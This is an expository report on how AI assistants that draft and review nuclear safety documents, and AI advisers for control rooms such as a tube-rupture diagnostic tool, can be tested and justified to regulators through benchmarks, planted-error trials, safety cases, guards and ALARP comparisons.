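Most of these assistants search a collection of documents before they write. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, that handles filings about electricity prices. The first version cut documents into pieces of a few hundred words, ranked the pieces by how well they matched the question, and gave the highest-ranked ones to the language model. If the right piece used different vocabulary from the question and ranked too low, the model could not retrieve it later. Supplying more text raised the cost and could make the important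 facts harder for the model to find.

The latest version searches repeatedly, opens whole documents and passes parts of the job to helper programs that return summaries. It can recover from a bad first search, but each summary is another step that can omit a condition or an exception.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant how soon a crew must isolate a ruptured steam generator. The assistant may cite a report that does not exist, which is easy to discover. It may misread a real report, perhaps by taking the time limit from another reactor or an old revision. Or it may give the right limit but omit that the limit applies only at full power.

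The hardest error to find is a wrong assumption in an otherwise sound document. A draft analysis might assume that the generator's relief valve closes again after opening. If the valve sticks open instead, far more radioactive steam could escape than the analysis predicts, even if every later calculation is correct and every citation is genuine. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, warns that generated text can look compliant while containing subtle errors and omissions.

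Testers can count a classifier's errors in a confusion matrix. A long draft is harder to test because it contains thousands of claims, and testers can count its omissions only if they have a separate list of what it should contain. No single test covers all these errors.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest test is an exam. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) uses the one that US reactor operators take. All the paper's questions come from public documents, so some may have been in a model's training data. A good mark also would not show that the model can find one wrong assumption in a long safety report.

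In *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a test closer to real review work. They wrote 200 questions about two chapters, totaling 512 pages, of the safety report for NuScale, a small US reactor design. Many answers require evidence from several sections, tables or drawings. Their program, which decides what to read next after each search, answered 81.5% of the questions correctly. Five other search methods using the same language model scored between 43.5% and 75.5%, so the language model an assistant uses is a poor guide to its accuracy.

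The overall score overstates the program's ability. Sixty-five questions asked for a judgement, such as whether the design meets a requirement. The right answer to 98% of these was "Yes", because safety reports describe designs that are meant to comply. The program scored 92.3% on them, less than it would have scored by always answering "Yes". It scored 76% on the other 135 questions.

Jeon and colleagues analysed the 38 wrong answers from a slightly different version of the program, which scored 81.0%. They attribute 29 mainly to wording, two to invention, one to a failed search and six to mixed causes. In one of the 29, the program was marked wrong after it gave the correct volume for a pressure vessel and also gave the volume of one part of it. The researchers therefore exclude the 29 and put the failure rate that matters in practice at 9 in 200, or 4.5%, and the rate of invention at 1%.

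That example supports their reading, but they separated the 29 answers using automated scores. The scores show that each answer largely agreed with the text the program had found, and that this text contained most of the evidence needed. An answer could pass both checks and still draw the wrong conclusion. Until experts read all 29, the failure rate could be from 4.5% to 19%, and that range assumes that the answers marked correct, by majority vote of three AI models, really were correct. The 1% is also uncertain, because two fabrications in 200 answers are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

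A licensee can write its own questions from its own documents and keep the answers private. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, so that the right response is "not found". Testers should also ask each question several times and in different words. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a medical study in which small changes of wording cut models' accuracy by up to 38%. An assistant with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time has only a 59% chance of answering it correctly five times in a row.

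### Checking each citation

To check citations, a reviewer splits the text into single claims, opens the source cited for each one and records whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The reviewer also has to confirm that the source is the current revision and applies to the plant in question.

Software can do a rough version of this check. One common measure, called faithfulness, is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports. Jeon and colleagues' abstract gives an accuracy of 81.5% and a faithfulness of 0.93, but these come from different versions of the program. The version with 81.5% accuracy had a faithfulness of 0.90. At a faithfulness of 0.93, a 200-page draft with ten claims per page would contain about 140 claims that the retrieved text doesn't support. Someone would have to check whether those claims are true, as some might be.

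The graders accepted another 38 answers as correct, nearly a quarter of all correct answers, although the program had not retrieved enough text to support them. The model apparently supplied the missing information from its training. Such answers are of limited use in a safety document because a reviewer cannot trace their source.

Citation checks cannot reveal a missing paragraph. They also fail to catch a wrong assumption if the draft cites a genuine document that makes the same assumption.

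### Documents with planted errors

Jeon and colleagues also had their program label the links between passages, for example to show whether a design "satisfies" or "violates" a requirement. The program labeled only three of 7,391 links "violates". Two of those involved systems that the requirement did not cover, and one involved partial compliance. Because the regulator had already certified the design, the test could not show whether the program would notice a real violation.

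To measure how well an AI finds errors in safety documents, testers need a document with known defects. Someone who understands the plant takes an approved safety report and changes a valve's capacity, deletes a condition, introduces a contradiction between two chapters or restores an assumption that a later design change made false. The testers then count how many of these errors the AI finds and how often it flags correct text. They should run the same test on reviewers working alone and on reviewers using the AI. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, as in a trial with operators.

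Two separate reviews can also give an estimate of the errors nobody planted. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a draft and another finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors and so probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total near

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 25 errors, so about five remain. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, more than that remain, and wrong assumptions are probably among the hard ones.

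### Comparison with expert drafts

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) describes Idaho National Laboratory's detailed plan for testing a complete AI draft. A Microsoft tool would write the preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a test facility for very small reactors. A human-written version already exists, and the US Department of Energy has approved it.

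The team will first check the AI's version for false statements, missing content and inconsistent units, and test whether its substance stays the same across repeated runs. Safety analysts who had no part in the original will then score the AI's version against it. Finally, the tool will write the document again in a different format, and Energy Department staff will carry out a mock review under the normal acceptance criteria.

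The test will be easier than real use in one respect. The team will choose the sources for each section with help from the approved document and the people who wrote it, but working out which calculations matter is a large part of a safety analyst's job. The analysts will also know which document came from the AI. In a blind comparison, they would receive both drafts in the same layout and in random order, and they would grade each error by its possible effect on safety. The testers would record the hours spent writing, checking and correcting each draft.

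The plan contains no results. Its claim that AI could cut drafting and review times by as much as 50% is a projection.

### Why a good score elsewhere is not enough

A high score on a public test may mean that the model had access to the answers or that the test is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems also had tests that rejected correct solutions.

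AI tools for nuclear work had no standard benchmarks in September 2025, according to an item from that month in Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Atomic Canyon, which sells such tools, planned to develop benchmarks with Idaho National Laboratory.

As with a retrained diagnosis model, test results for one version of an assistant may not hold for the next. Users of Microsoft's drafting tool can swap one language model for another, and a supplier may change the search method or the built-in instructions without changing the tool's name. The overall score may not change even when the errors do. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 180 of 200 questions correctly, but the new one corrects 12 old errors and makes 12 new ones. Engineers who have learned where the old version was weak will now look for errors in the wrong places.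 Comparing the two versions' answers question by question would reveal the change.

### What the deployments have measured

Atomic Canyon's document assistant, NIVA, became available across the US nuclear fleet in August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it searches by meaning as well as by keyword, and the company trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of the US regulator's data. Early users in a six-month pilot included Constellation, which runs 21 reactors. The article doesn't report how accurate NIVA is or how many documents it misses. A plant would most need the number of missed documents if its engineers stopped searching for themselves.

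The US regulator launched its own assistant, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the assistant runs on an OpenAI model and answers from the regulator's documents. Its use is voluntary, and the agency presents it as an aid to experts, not a replacement. Staff have also compared OpenAI and Google models on public data, but FedScoop reports no scores from that comparison or for SimplifAI.

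The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) reports that a tool from Everstar converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an application to the US regulator. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies that part as chapter 5. The department says the tool produced 208 pages in a day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks.

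An expert then checked the pages for accuracy, gaps and consistency. The department reports that the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth", but it does not say how many errors the expert found, how serious they were or how long the check took. Checking would take one person about 35 hours at ten minutes a page, or more than five weeks at an hour a page. The department also compares the tool's time with a typical time, not with that of a team doing the same job in parallel.

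The tool started from a finished safety analysis, so the result applies more to converting documents than to analysing hazards. The department says the tool "comprehensively" identified missing information, but confirming this would require an independent list of the gaps. The department was still developing a scoring method when it announced the result.

All three accounts report benefits, but none reports how many errors the tools made. The tools may be accurate, but a licensee cannot tell from these accounts how much checking it could safely drop.

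### The case for using them

The volume of paper is a problem. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on its application. According to Sinha Roy and colleagues, the regulator's review took over 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. That averages seven and a half minutes a page, so reviewers could hardly have studied everything closely. A tool that finds the relevant pages could give them more time for the difficult ones.

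Staff are also scarce. The US regulator took an average of 148 days to hire someone in the 2023 fiscal year, and a 2025 presidential order limits its reviews of new reactors to 18 months. Atomic Canyon's chief executive told Axios that AI should help plant workers do more and never replace them.

Software can apply the same check to every page, whereas people get tired and differ in how they apply it. But if an applicant's drafting tool and a regulator's review tool use related models, both may miss the same error.

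Dave and colleagues, from two US national laboratories, propose having the applicant's and the regulator's AI systems exchange questions and answers directly, with people still making the main safety decisions. They estimate that this would shorten a 42-month review to 15 months and cut its cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. These figures come from a model of the process, not from a completed review.

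### Writing as a way of understanding

Guerra and Khlaaf object that such proposals misunderstand the purpose of licensing. They argue that the documents are meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. A team that writes its own safety case has to identify what can go wrong, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. If an AI writes the case, the licensee may not come to understand the plant's risks.

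They also doubt that the tools save time. An expert has to read convincing text closely enough to find subtle errors while resisting the tendency to trust it, and they think this would probably take longer than writing without AI. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. They also cite a 2025 NASA review that found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work, or of what the different methods cost.

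Their evidence on accuracy is weaker. GPT-4o and a Claude model scored below 50% on short factual questions, but those models are now old, and the test did not involve searching a plant's documents. The programming study is also only indirect evidence about safety analysts. The gap that NASA found affects both sides, since nobody has shown whether AI drafting preserves or destroys understanding.

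Engineers can lose understanding when AI drafts a safety document, even if the text is perfect. How much they lose depends on which work the AI takes over. Engineers who have already analysed a tube rupture lose little if a tool reformats their analysis, but engineers lose much more if the tool decides which valve failures to consider. A licensee could test this by having one team draft a section by hand and another draft it with AI. Independent examiners could then ask both teams to explain, without notes, which assumptions matter most and what would change if one were false.

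### What happens to reviewers over the years

Stein argues that people who check documents have advantages over people handling a control room emergency. They have time to think, several of them examine the same issue, and they have to write down their reasons. But he expects that using a reliable tool for months or years will change how they work.

Reviewers may gradually come to assume that nothing is wrong when the tool flags no problems. The documents are so long that reviewers have a strong incentive to accept the AI's completeness check and stop reading the record themselves. Skills they no longer practise will fade, including those they need to recognise the AI's mistakes. And when several people sign off a review, each may assume that another has checked the AI's work.

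Stein proposes five safeguards. The table gives the evidence behind each one.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A qualified person judges safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's answer | Medical and aviation experiments in which people followed wrong advice |
| The AI displays its assumptions, limits and confidence | General research on automation, and nuclear guidance on display design |
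| Every finding links to the rule, document or fact behind it | Mainly reasoning about what makes an audit possible |
| Staff regularly do some reviews without AI | Research on automation and skills, and a comparison with pilot training |
| A named person answers for each judgement, and managers monitor how reviewers use the AI | Experiments on personal accountability |

None of the five is based on measurements of nuclear reviewers working with AI. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because this use is so new. The nuclear sources he draws on are mostly guidance for judging the systems that plants install, not the regulator's own reviewing. The predicted decline over years is an extrapolation, because experiments on automation bias usually last hours.

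The safeguards are still reasonable precautions, and the monitoring would help produce the missing evidence. Stein suggests tracking how often reviewers accept the AI's findings, how often they record disagreement, how thoroughly they check, and how many planted errors they catch in blind tests. A high acceptance rate could mean that the tool is good or that reviewers have stopped checking, and planted errors help distinguish the two.

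These tests have to be large enough to show a decline. Suppose a regulator plants 20 errors each quarter. If reviewers catch 18 in one quarter and 14 in a later one, the drop could easily be due to chance. A drop from 72 of 80 in the first year to 56 of 80 in the second is almost certainly not due to chance.

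## How regulators weigh the evidence in a safety case

By this stage, the licensee in the tube-rupture example might have measured its crews' error rate, tested the adviser on withheld accidents, run a crew trial and completed several years of shadow operation. No single result shows that crews may follow the advice, so the licensee has to connect the results in a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in its setting. The regulator's inspectors then look for points where the argument could fail.

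### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the adviser makes errors in fewer than 1 in 100 tube ruptures". Evidence is something an inspector can check, such as the record of 299 simulated ruptures without an error. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In this example, it has to justify the assumptions behind the test, such as that the simulated ruptures resembled real ones. An inspector may accept that the adviser passed the test but still reject the argument that it would do as well in a real accident.

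The licensee divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For the tube-rupture adviser, the broad claim might be:

*At full power, crews may open the procedure that version 1 of the adviser recommends unless something contradicts it. This makes a release after a tube rupture less likely than it is now, and the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.*

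The claim covers only one version of the model, one operating state and one step of weight. It does not cover start-up, a retrained model or dropping the engineer's separate diagnosis. The table sets out a short case for the claim. Claims 1, 2 and 5 in the table are based on the three claims from ONR's 2026 sandbox.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover the errors that matter | Analysis of how fast a generator fills; a study of how advice could mislead a crew | The deadline and the list of dangerous errors come from this plant's own analysis | A hazard nobody listed, such as leaks in two generators |
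| 2. The adviser meets the requirements | Tests on withheld accidents, failed sensors and unfamiliar events; a check of every signal from generator to screen | The tests span the validated range, and the supplier never saw them | A simulator that misrepresents real ruptures |
| 3. Crews do better with the adviser | A full-scope simulator trial with right, wrong and blank advice | Licensed crews used their normal procedures and met errors the adviser really makes | Crews that check less after a year of good advice |
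| 4. Something else catches wrong advice in time | Tests of a guard; timed exercises with the engineer's separate diagnosis | The safeguards do not rely on the adviser's screen or on the same sensors | One failed sensor that misleads everyone |
| 5. Claims 1 to 4 will stay true | A frozen model, planted errors in training, set triggers for new tests | Monitoring would reveal a change before it did harm | Slow drift in something nobody measures |
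| 6. No reasonably practicable alternative is safer | A comparison with clearer displays, more training and no change | The same measures of benefit and harm apply to every option | A cheap option nobody considered |

The broad claim needs all six. If the licensee is 95% confident in each of the first five and its doubts about them are unrelated, its confidence that all five hold is

0.95⁵ = 77%.

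If the regulator does not know how the doubts are related, the figure could be as low as 75%. A very strong result for one claim cannot make up for a weak result for another. Claim 3 would probably be the weakest today, because the published nuclear studies with licensed crews report hardly any error rates. Another million simulator runs of the adviser alone would not strengthen it.

Claim 1 is also harder to support than it looks. ONR points out that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point, making even failures hard to identify. Published lists of AI principles, such as transparency and human oversight, do not fill this gap. Adelard finds little discussion of how to apply them to a real system, and suggests turning each principle into claims that evidence can support. For example, "the adviser is transparent" might become "an operator can find the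 readings behind a diagnosis within thirty seconds", which testers can check on a simulator.

### Good development and independent checks

In its guidance, ONR asks for two kinds of support for computer-based safety systems. *Production excellence* concerns how the supplier built the system. The supplier should follow accepted standards, run a quality assurance programme and test every function. If inspectors find weaknesses in this process, the licensee has to do further work to compensate for those specific weaknesses.

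*Independent confidence-building measures* are checks of the finished product by people outside the supplier's team, who might analyse the code with different tools or run their own statistical tests. A supplier that misunderstood what a system should do may repeat the mistake in its tests, so there is reason for outside checks even when the development record is excellent.

For the tube-rupture adviser, production excellence would include records of where the data came from, who labelled them, how many versions the supplier tried and why it chose the alarm threshold. The independent measures could include tests on the accidents the licensee withheld and runs on another team's simulator. Analysing the code would achieve less than it does for ordinary software, because the program that runs a neural network can be short and correct while the learned numbers inside it are wrong. The safety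 case would therefore depend more on testing, but CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety.

A supplier may refuse to share its training data or detailed test results because they are commercially valuable. ONR expects the licensee to be an "intelligent customer", with enough knowledge to judge what it buys. The licensee also remains legally accountable whatever the contract says, so it should agree on access to this evidence with the supplier before signing.

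It is uncertain how well this two-part approach suits machine learning. Adelard recommends that ONR consider replacing it with more detailed claims and evidence about specific system properties. For example, an inspector could ask for evidence that the adviser tolerates a frozen sensor, rather than infer this from the quality of the supplier's process.

### The AMLAS method

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), builds a safety argument alongside the model. It has six stages, shown here for the tube-rupture adviser:

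1. **Scope.** The team describes the control room, the hazards and the part the model plays in them. It then decides which safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** It turns these into measurable targets, such as naming the right generator within three minutes in 99% of ruptures, even with one radiation monitor out of service.
3. **Data.** It specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
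4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, record their design choices and test candidate versions.
5. **Verification.** People outside the development team check the finished model against each requirement, using data the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the plant's signals, tests it in realistic use and plans for inputs that break its assumptions.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with an argument and its evidence, and the team revisits earlier work if the evidence falls short, so gaps become visible early. At stage 3, for example, the team would have to justify relying almost entirely on simulated ruptures.

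AMLAS covers the machine-learning component and starts from the safety requirements of the wider system, so it would support claims 1 and 2 in the table much more than claim 3, about the crew, or claim 6, about the alternatives. Participants in the 2026 sandbox studied it as an example from the car industry and also looked at approaches from medicine. ONR expects that, in the near term, each nuclear application will probably need its own evidence framework, in proportion to the AI's role.

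### Comparing the alternatives

The UK's legal test for risk, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires a licensee to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The licensee therefore has to show that it has not passed over a better option, as well as showing that the AI adviser is acceptable.

ONR wants the comparison to cover the benefits and risks of using AI over the system's whole life. This can change the result. Suppose a reactor has one tube rupture in 500 years of operation, and the adviser reduces wrong diagnoses from 5% to 2.2%. Over 40 years, the expected number of wrong diagnoses it prevents is

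40 × (1/500) × 0.028 = 0.0022, or about 1 in 450.

The same reactor might have 40 ordinary shutdowns in that time. If the adviser raises a false rupture alarm in 1% of them, and crews act on half of these alarms, it would cause an expected 0.2 wrong actions, about 90 times as many as it prevents. Isolating a healthy generator after an ordinary shutdown is usually much less serious than failing to isolate a broken one, so the adviser could still be worthwhile. But the licensee would have to show that the difference in consequences outweighs the factor of 90, or reduce the false alarms. It could also count the adviser's benefits in other accidents.

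Keeping the present arrangement also carries risk, and Adelard notes that an assessment could combine a project's safety benefits with the risks of not going ahead. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example in which such an assessment favours AI. A machine handling radioactive material in a glove box might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid.

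The comparison should also include simpler options. A display that shows the radiation level and the unexplained rise in water level side by side for each generator might prevent half of the misdiagnoses at a fraction of the cost. The adviser would then get credit only for preventing errors that remained. ONR acknowledges that there is often little real-world data for such comparisons, because AI is new.

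A new system may also make the risk more uncertain for a while. ONR accepts this if the licensee keeps the risk tolerable and ALARP throughout, perhaps with extra safeguards during commissioning and early operation. Removing an existing safeguard is harder to defend. A licensee that wants to drop the engineer's separate diagnosis cannot easily argue that continuing it is impracticable, because engineers at the plant have been doing it for years.

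### Grading the risk

Regulators ask for stronger evidence when a failure could do more harm. The table gives Adelard's full grading by consequence and detectability.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failure** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failure** | Low | Medium | High |

An undetectable failure probably stays hidden until it starts to affect other systems. The same adviser can have both detectable and undetectable failures. If its computer crashes and the screen goes blank, a simple warning light can alert the crew. If the model runs normally but fails to recognise a rupture, the screen is also blank, but nothing warns them. A single grade for the whole system would hide this difference, so it makes sense to grade each kind of failure separately.

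Adelard also describes four classes of system, from the easiest to justify to the hardest.

| Class | Example | Central question for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when parts need maintenance | Can a failure disturb any safety function? |
| Some safety risk, which other systems can limit | AI that adjusts equipment within hard limits | Do the limits and monitors stop most failures? |
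| Some safety risk that is difficult to limit | An autonomous system with a safe state to fall back on, whose decisions a simpler model can veto | Are the consequences tolerable even if nobody spots the failure? |
| Safety-critical, under tight constraints | AI whose failure would significantly affect safety functions | Is the remaining risk ALARP, and do the constraints leave any benefit? |

The tube-rupture adviser could move from one class to another without any change to its software. If the crew reads it only after making its own diagnosis, it might belong in the first class. If the crew follows it unless something contradicts it, its class depends on how many wrong diagnoses a guard can stop. If the plant also drops the engineer's diagnosis, it may belong in the fourth class.

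Adelard recommends that the industry start with simpler and less critical systems. It advises against sorting the difficulty of assurance into fixed levels, because the difficulty depends on how well engineers can understand and test a particular model, and the techniques are changing quickly.

### How guards reduce the reliability an AI needs

A guard is a simpler, separately justified component or rule that limits or blocks unsafe outputs. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC know of no way to quantify the probability that an AI component within a system will fail, so they suggest that confidence may have to come from the design of the whole system. Statistical tests can put an upper bound on the error rate, but only for cases like those tested.

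Suppose the licensee wants wrong recommendations to reach the crew in no more than 1 rupture in 10,000. Without a guard, the adviser itself has to be that reliable, which takes 29,956 independent test cases with no errors. If a guard blocks 99% of wrong recommendations, the adviser needs an error rate of only 1 in 100:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

This requires 299 error-free cases from the adviser. The licensee also has to justify the guard, which is easier because engineers can read a simple rule line by line and test it on hundreds of deliberately wrong diagnoses.

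For the tube-rupture adviser, the guard could block "rupture in A" unless A's water level is rising faster than its water supply explains or the radiation on its steam line is high. If the break is in B and A's readings are normal, the guard blocks the recommendation. But if A's flow meter reads too low, A's level will seem to rise faster than its water supply explains. The adviser and the guard could then both be wrong, because they depend on the same meter.

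Wrong advice that is plausible limits what any guard can do. Suppose a fifth of the adviser's wrong recommendations fit the rule, so the guard passes them all, and it still blocks 99% of the rest. The rate of wrong recommendations reaching the crew is then

0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.0021, or about 1 in 480.

Even a guard that blocked every implausible error would improve this only to 1 in 500. To do better, the licensee needs a more accurate adviser or an independent source of information, such as a laboratory sample from each generator.

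Protection elsewhere in the plant counts only if it addresses the same hazard. The automatic system that shuts down the reactor is very reliable, but it does not choose which generator to isolate, so it gives no protection against advice that names the wrong one. Similarly, a guard that blocks wrong outputs does not protect against missing ones.

A person can act as a guard but may miss many errors. If crews accept 60% of wrong diagnoses, they reduce the adviser's errors by only 40%, far less than the hundredfold reduction in the example.

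Frequent errors also give a guard more chances to fail. A guard that fails once in every 100 demands lets through about one unsafe output a century if the AI produces one a year, but about one every two years if the AI produces one a week.

Adding AI can change how much the plant depends on existing equipment. The IAEA gives the example of a sensor that supplies data to an AI system that has safety significance. The sensor may now matter more to safety, so the licensee should reconsider its safety classification. A steam-line radiation monitor, for instance, might need better maintenance or a backup once an AI adviser depends on it.

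### What different regulators ask for

**United Kingdom.** UK law mostly sets goals. It requires the licensee to control the risk but does not specify the technology. ONR believes this accommodates AI better than a system of detailed rules, which take time to catch up. But a licensee cannot look up how much evidence is enough, particularly while good practice for AI is still developing.

ONR reports that research it commissioned has not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it also sees signs that a suitable system design could make an adequate safety case possible in some applications, which is the reasoning behind guards.

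**United States.** US regulation relies more on written rules, which become stricter as equipment becomes more important to safety. In *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) found that the rules did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. They concluded that AI must still meet the requirements for instrumentation and control systems because it runs on digital equipment. They favoured filling gaps with guidance because new rules could add uncertainty.

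In October 2024, the NRC published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though clarification or more guidance might help in some areas. For example, a guide written for ordinary software may expect tests that trace each function to a written requirement, but a learned model such as the tube-rupture adviser has no such list of functions. The existing rules therefore leave room for an application, but the applicant still has to work out what evidence would satisfy them.

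The NRC's web page on this work now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, even for software that sorts event reports. The new term does not indicate how capable the systems are. The agency is also working with French and German organisations on a method for evaluating language-processing tools in nuclear oversight, with experts still making the judgements.

In their joint 2024 paper, the Canadian, UK and US regulators advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse its failures more completely. For an AI system that helps control room operators, they suggest starting with existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification. The licensee would then identify where the AI does not fit those standards and find another way to manage the remaining risk. The regulators doubt that agreed standards for nuclear AI will arrive soon.

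They recommend designing for continuous monitoring of both the AI and the plant around it. Limiting the AI's possible outputs leaves less to monitor. They also recommend dividing a system into modules with separate jobs. The tube-rupture adviser could have one module that checks the sensors, another that identifies the type of accident and a third that locates the damaged generator. If it named the wrong generator in a test, engineers could see which module had failed, which would be much harder with one large model.

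Although the three regulators cooperate, each may still carry out its own assessment of an AI system that another has approved.

In its 2025 publication, the IAEA tells developers to ask at the start what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and whether the system needs limits on its use. It describes regulation in proportion to risk, with more scrutiny for AI that takes part in critical decisions. It also advises licensees to talk to the regulator early, even if they think the AI does not affect the basis of the plant's licence.

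According to the IAEA, explainability usually takes priority over predictive accuracy in safety-critical applications. A more explainable model that is wrong more often may still be worth using if its explainability lets engineers verify the whole model in advance. The case for it is weaker if the licensee only hopes that explanations will help a supervisor reject bad advice, since experiments have found little evidence that they do.

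The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project runs sandbox exercises for regulators and companies from several countries. About 30 people took part in its Toronto workshop in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They worked on a mock safety case for an AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the results.

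The participants considered using such a system to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This would give the AI great weight, because the plant would rely on its warnings in place of some of the safety margin. The participants wanted diverse and redundant barriers to remain, and concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences. They suggested, among other things, using fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output.

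They also saw a legal difficulty in letting a regulator watch live plant data, because people might start to expect it to act on what it saw, which could blur the licensee's responsibility. They recommended a new group to write technical guidance on matters such as validation and uncertainty. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) gives September 2027 as the project's end date, so further exercises are likely. As of April 2026, the IAEA was also preparing a technical document on the safety and security of nuclear AI.

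### Which texts bind

| Text | Force |
|---|---|
| UK safety law and nuclear site licence conditions | Binding, including the duty to reduce risks ALARP |
| ONR's assessment principles and technical guides | Guidance for inspectors; a licensee may meet the law in another way |
| US federal regulations and the terms of a plant's licence | Binding |
| US regulatory guides | Acceptable ways to comply; a licensee may propose others |
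| 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Neither requirements nor guidance |
| ONR's 2026 sandbox report | Not a formal regulatory position |
| IAEA's 2025 publication | Expert advice, not a consensus of member states |
| Adelard's 2026 reports | Research for ONR, with no legal force |
| The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise | Findings from a mock case, with no legal force |

The binding texts in the table apply to any technology, and every text written specifically for AI is advisory. A licensee could therefore ignore the four classes or the advice on modules without breaking the law. It would still have to show in another way that it had controlled the risk, and an inspector could ask why it had rejected advice that others follow. Advice can become binding, for example if a licensee commits to following it as a condition of its licence.

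### Whether outperforming people on average is enough

The argument for accepting an AI adviser that sometimes makes mistakes is that it can reduce the total number of errors. If crews alone misdiagnose 5% of ruptures and crews with the adviser misdiagnose 2.2%, the adviser would prevent 28 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 ruptures. A regulator that rejected it for being imperfect would be accepting more wrong diagnoses. Regulators don't require operators to be perfect, and Adelard accepts that a plant has to tolerate some incorrect AI outputs to gain the benefits.

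One objection is that an average can hide the worst cases. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 ruptures and assumes that crews follow the adviser every time.

| | Errors by crews alone | Errors with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary ruptures | 20 | 5 |
| 10 ruptures with leaks in two generators | 6 | 10 |
| All 1,000 ruptures | 26 | 15 |
| Harm, if an error in a double leak counts 20 times | 140 | 205 |

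The adviser makes far fewer errors but does more harm, as it would whenever an error in a double leak is more than about four times as serious as an ordinary one. Supporters can reply that the licensee should compare harm instead of counting errors, and that a better adviser would leave its screen blank in a double leak. Crews would then handle those ten ruptures themselves, and the totals would be 11 errors and 125 units of harm, better than either column. The reply is sound if the adviser can recognise double leaks. But in tests, the accident-diagnosis program SCOPE was poor at recognising some unfamiliar accidents that resembled familiar ones.

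AI may also make new kinds of error. Existing procedures have checks at the points where people are known to make mistakes. For example, a colleague confirms which valve an operator is about to close. A model may fail where there is no check because nobody expected an error there. Careful hazard studies can find some of these failures in advance, and Adelard recommends compiling a catalogue of typical AI failures to guide these studies. Ordinary digital equipment also brought new failures, which the industry learned to manage. The risk of new errors is therefore a much better reason to introduce AI slowly than to never use it.

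Shared failures are more troubling because they do not show up in an average. Suppose a disturbance on the electricity grid affects ten reactors at once. If each crew has a 2% chance of misreading the situation and their errors are independent, the chance that five or more crews get it wrong is less than one in a million. If all ten follow the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of misreading this kind of event, there is a 1% chance that all ten get it wrong. Using the AI halves the expected number of errors but makes a simultaneous emergency at many sites far more likely.

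The example overstates how independent the crews' errors are, since crews share procedures and training. A shared model also has an advantage, because engineers who discover a flaw can correct it at every plant. But a grid disturbance could expose the flaw at all ten plants on the same day, before engineers have found it. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for more evidence for a model that many plants use than for one that a single plant uses.

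The loss of skills is probably the weakest objection on average risk alone. Suppose the adviser is unavailable in 5% of ruptures, and crews that have come to depend on it misdiagnose 20% of those, up from 5% before. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 2.2% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.1%,

which is still below 5%. The unaided rate would have to reach about 58% to cancel the benefit. Regular practice without the adviser would reduce the problem further. The calculation is less reassuring if the adviser tends to fail in the hardest accidents, because crews would then need their skills most when they had practised them least.

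An AI adviser that outperforms people on average can still fail the legal test under ALARP. It could halve the crews' errors, for example, and still fail if the licensee had not installed a cheap safeguard that would remove most of the remaining ones.

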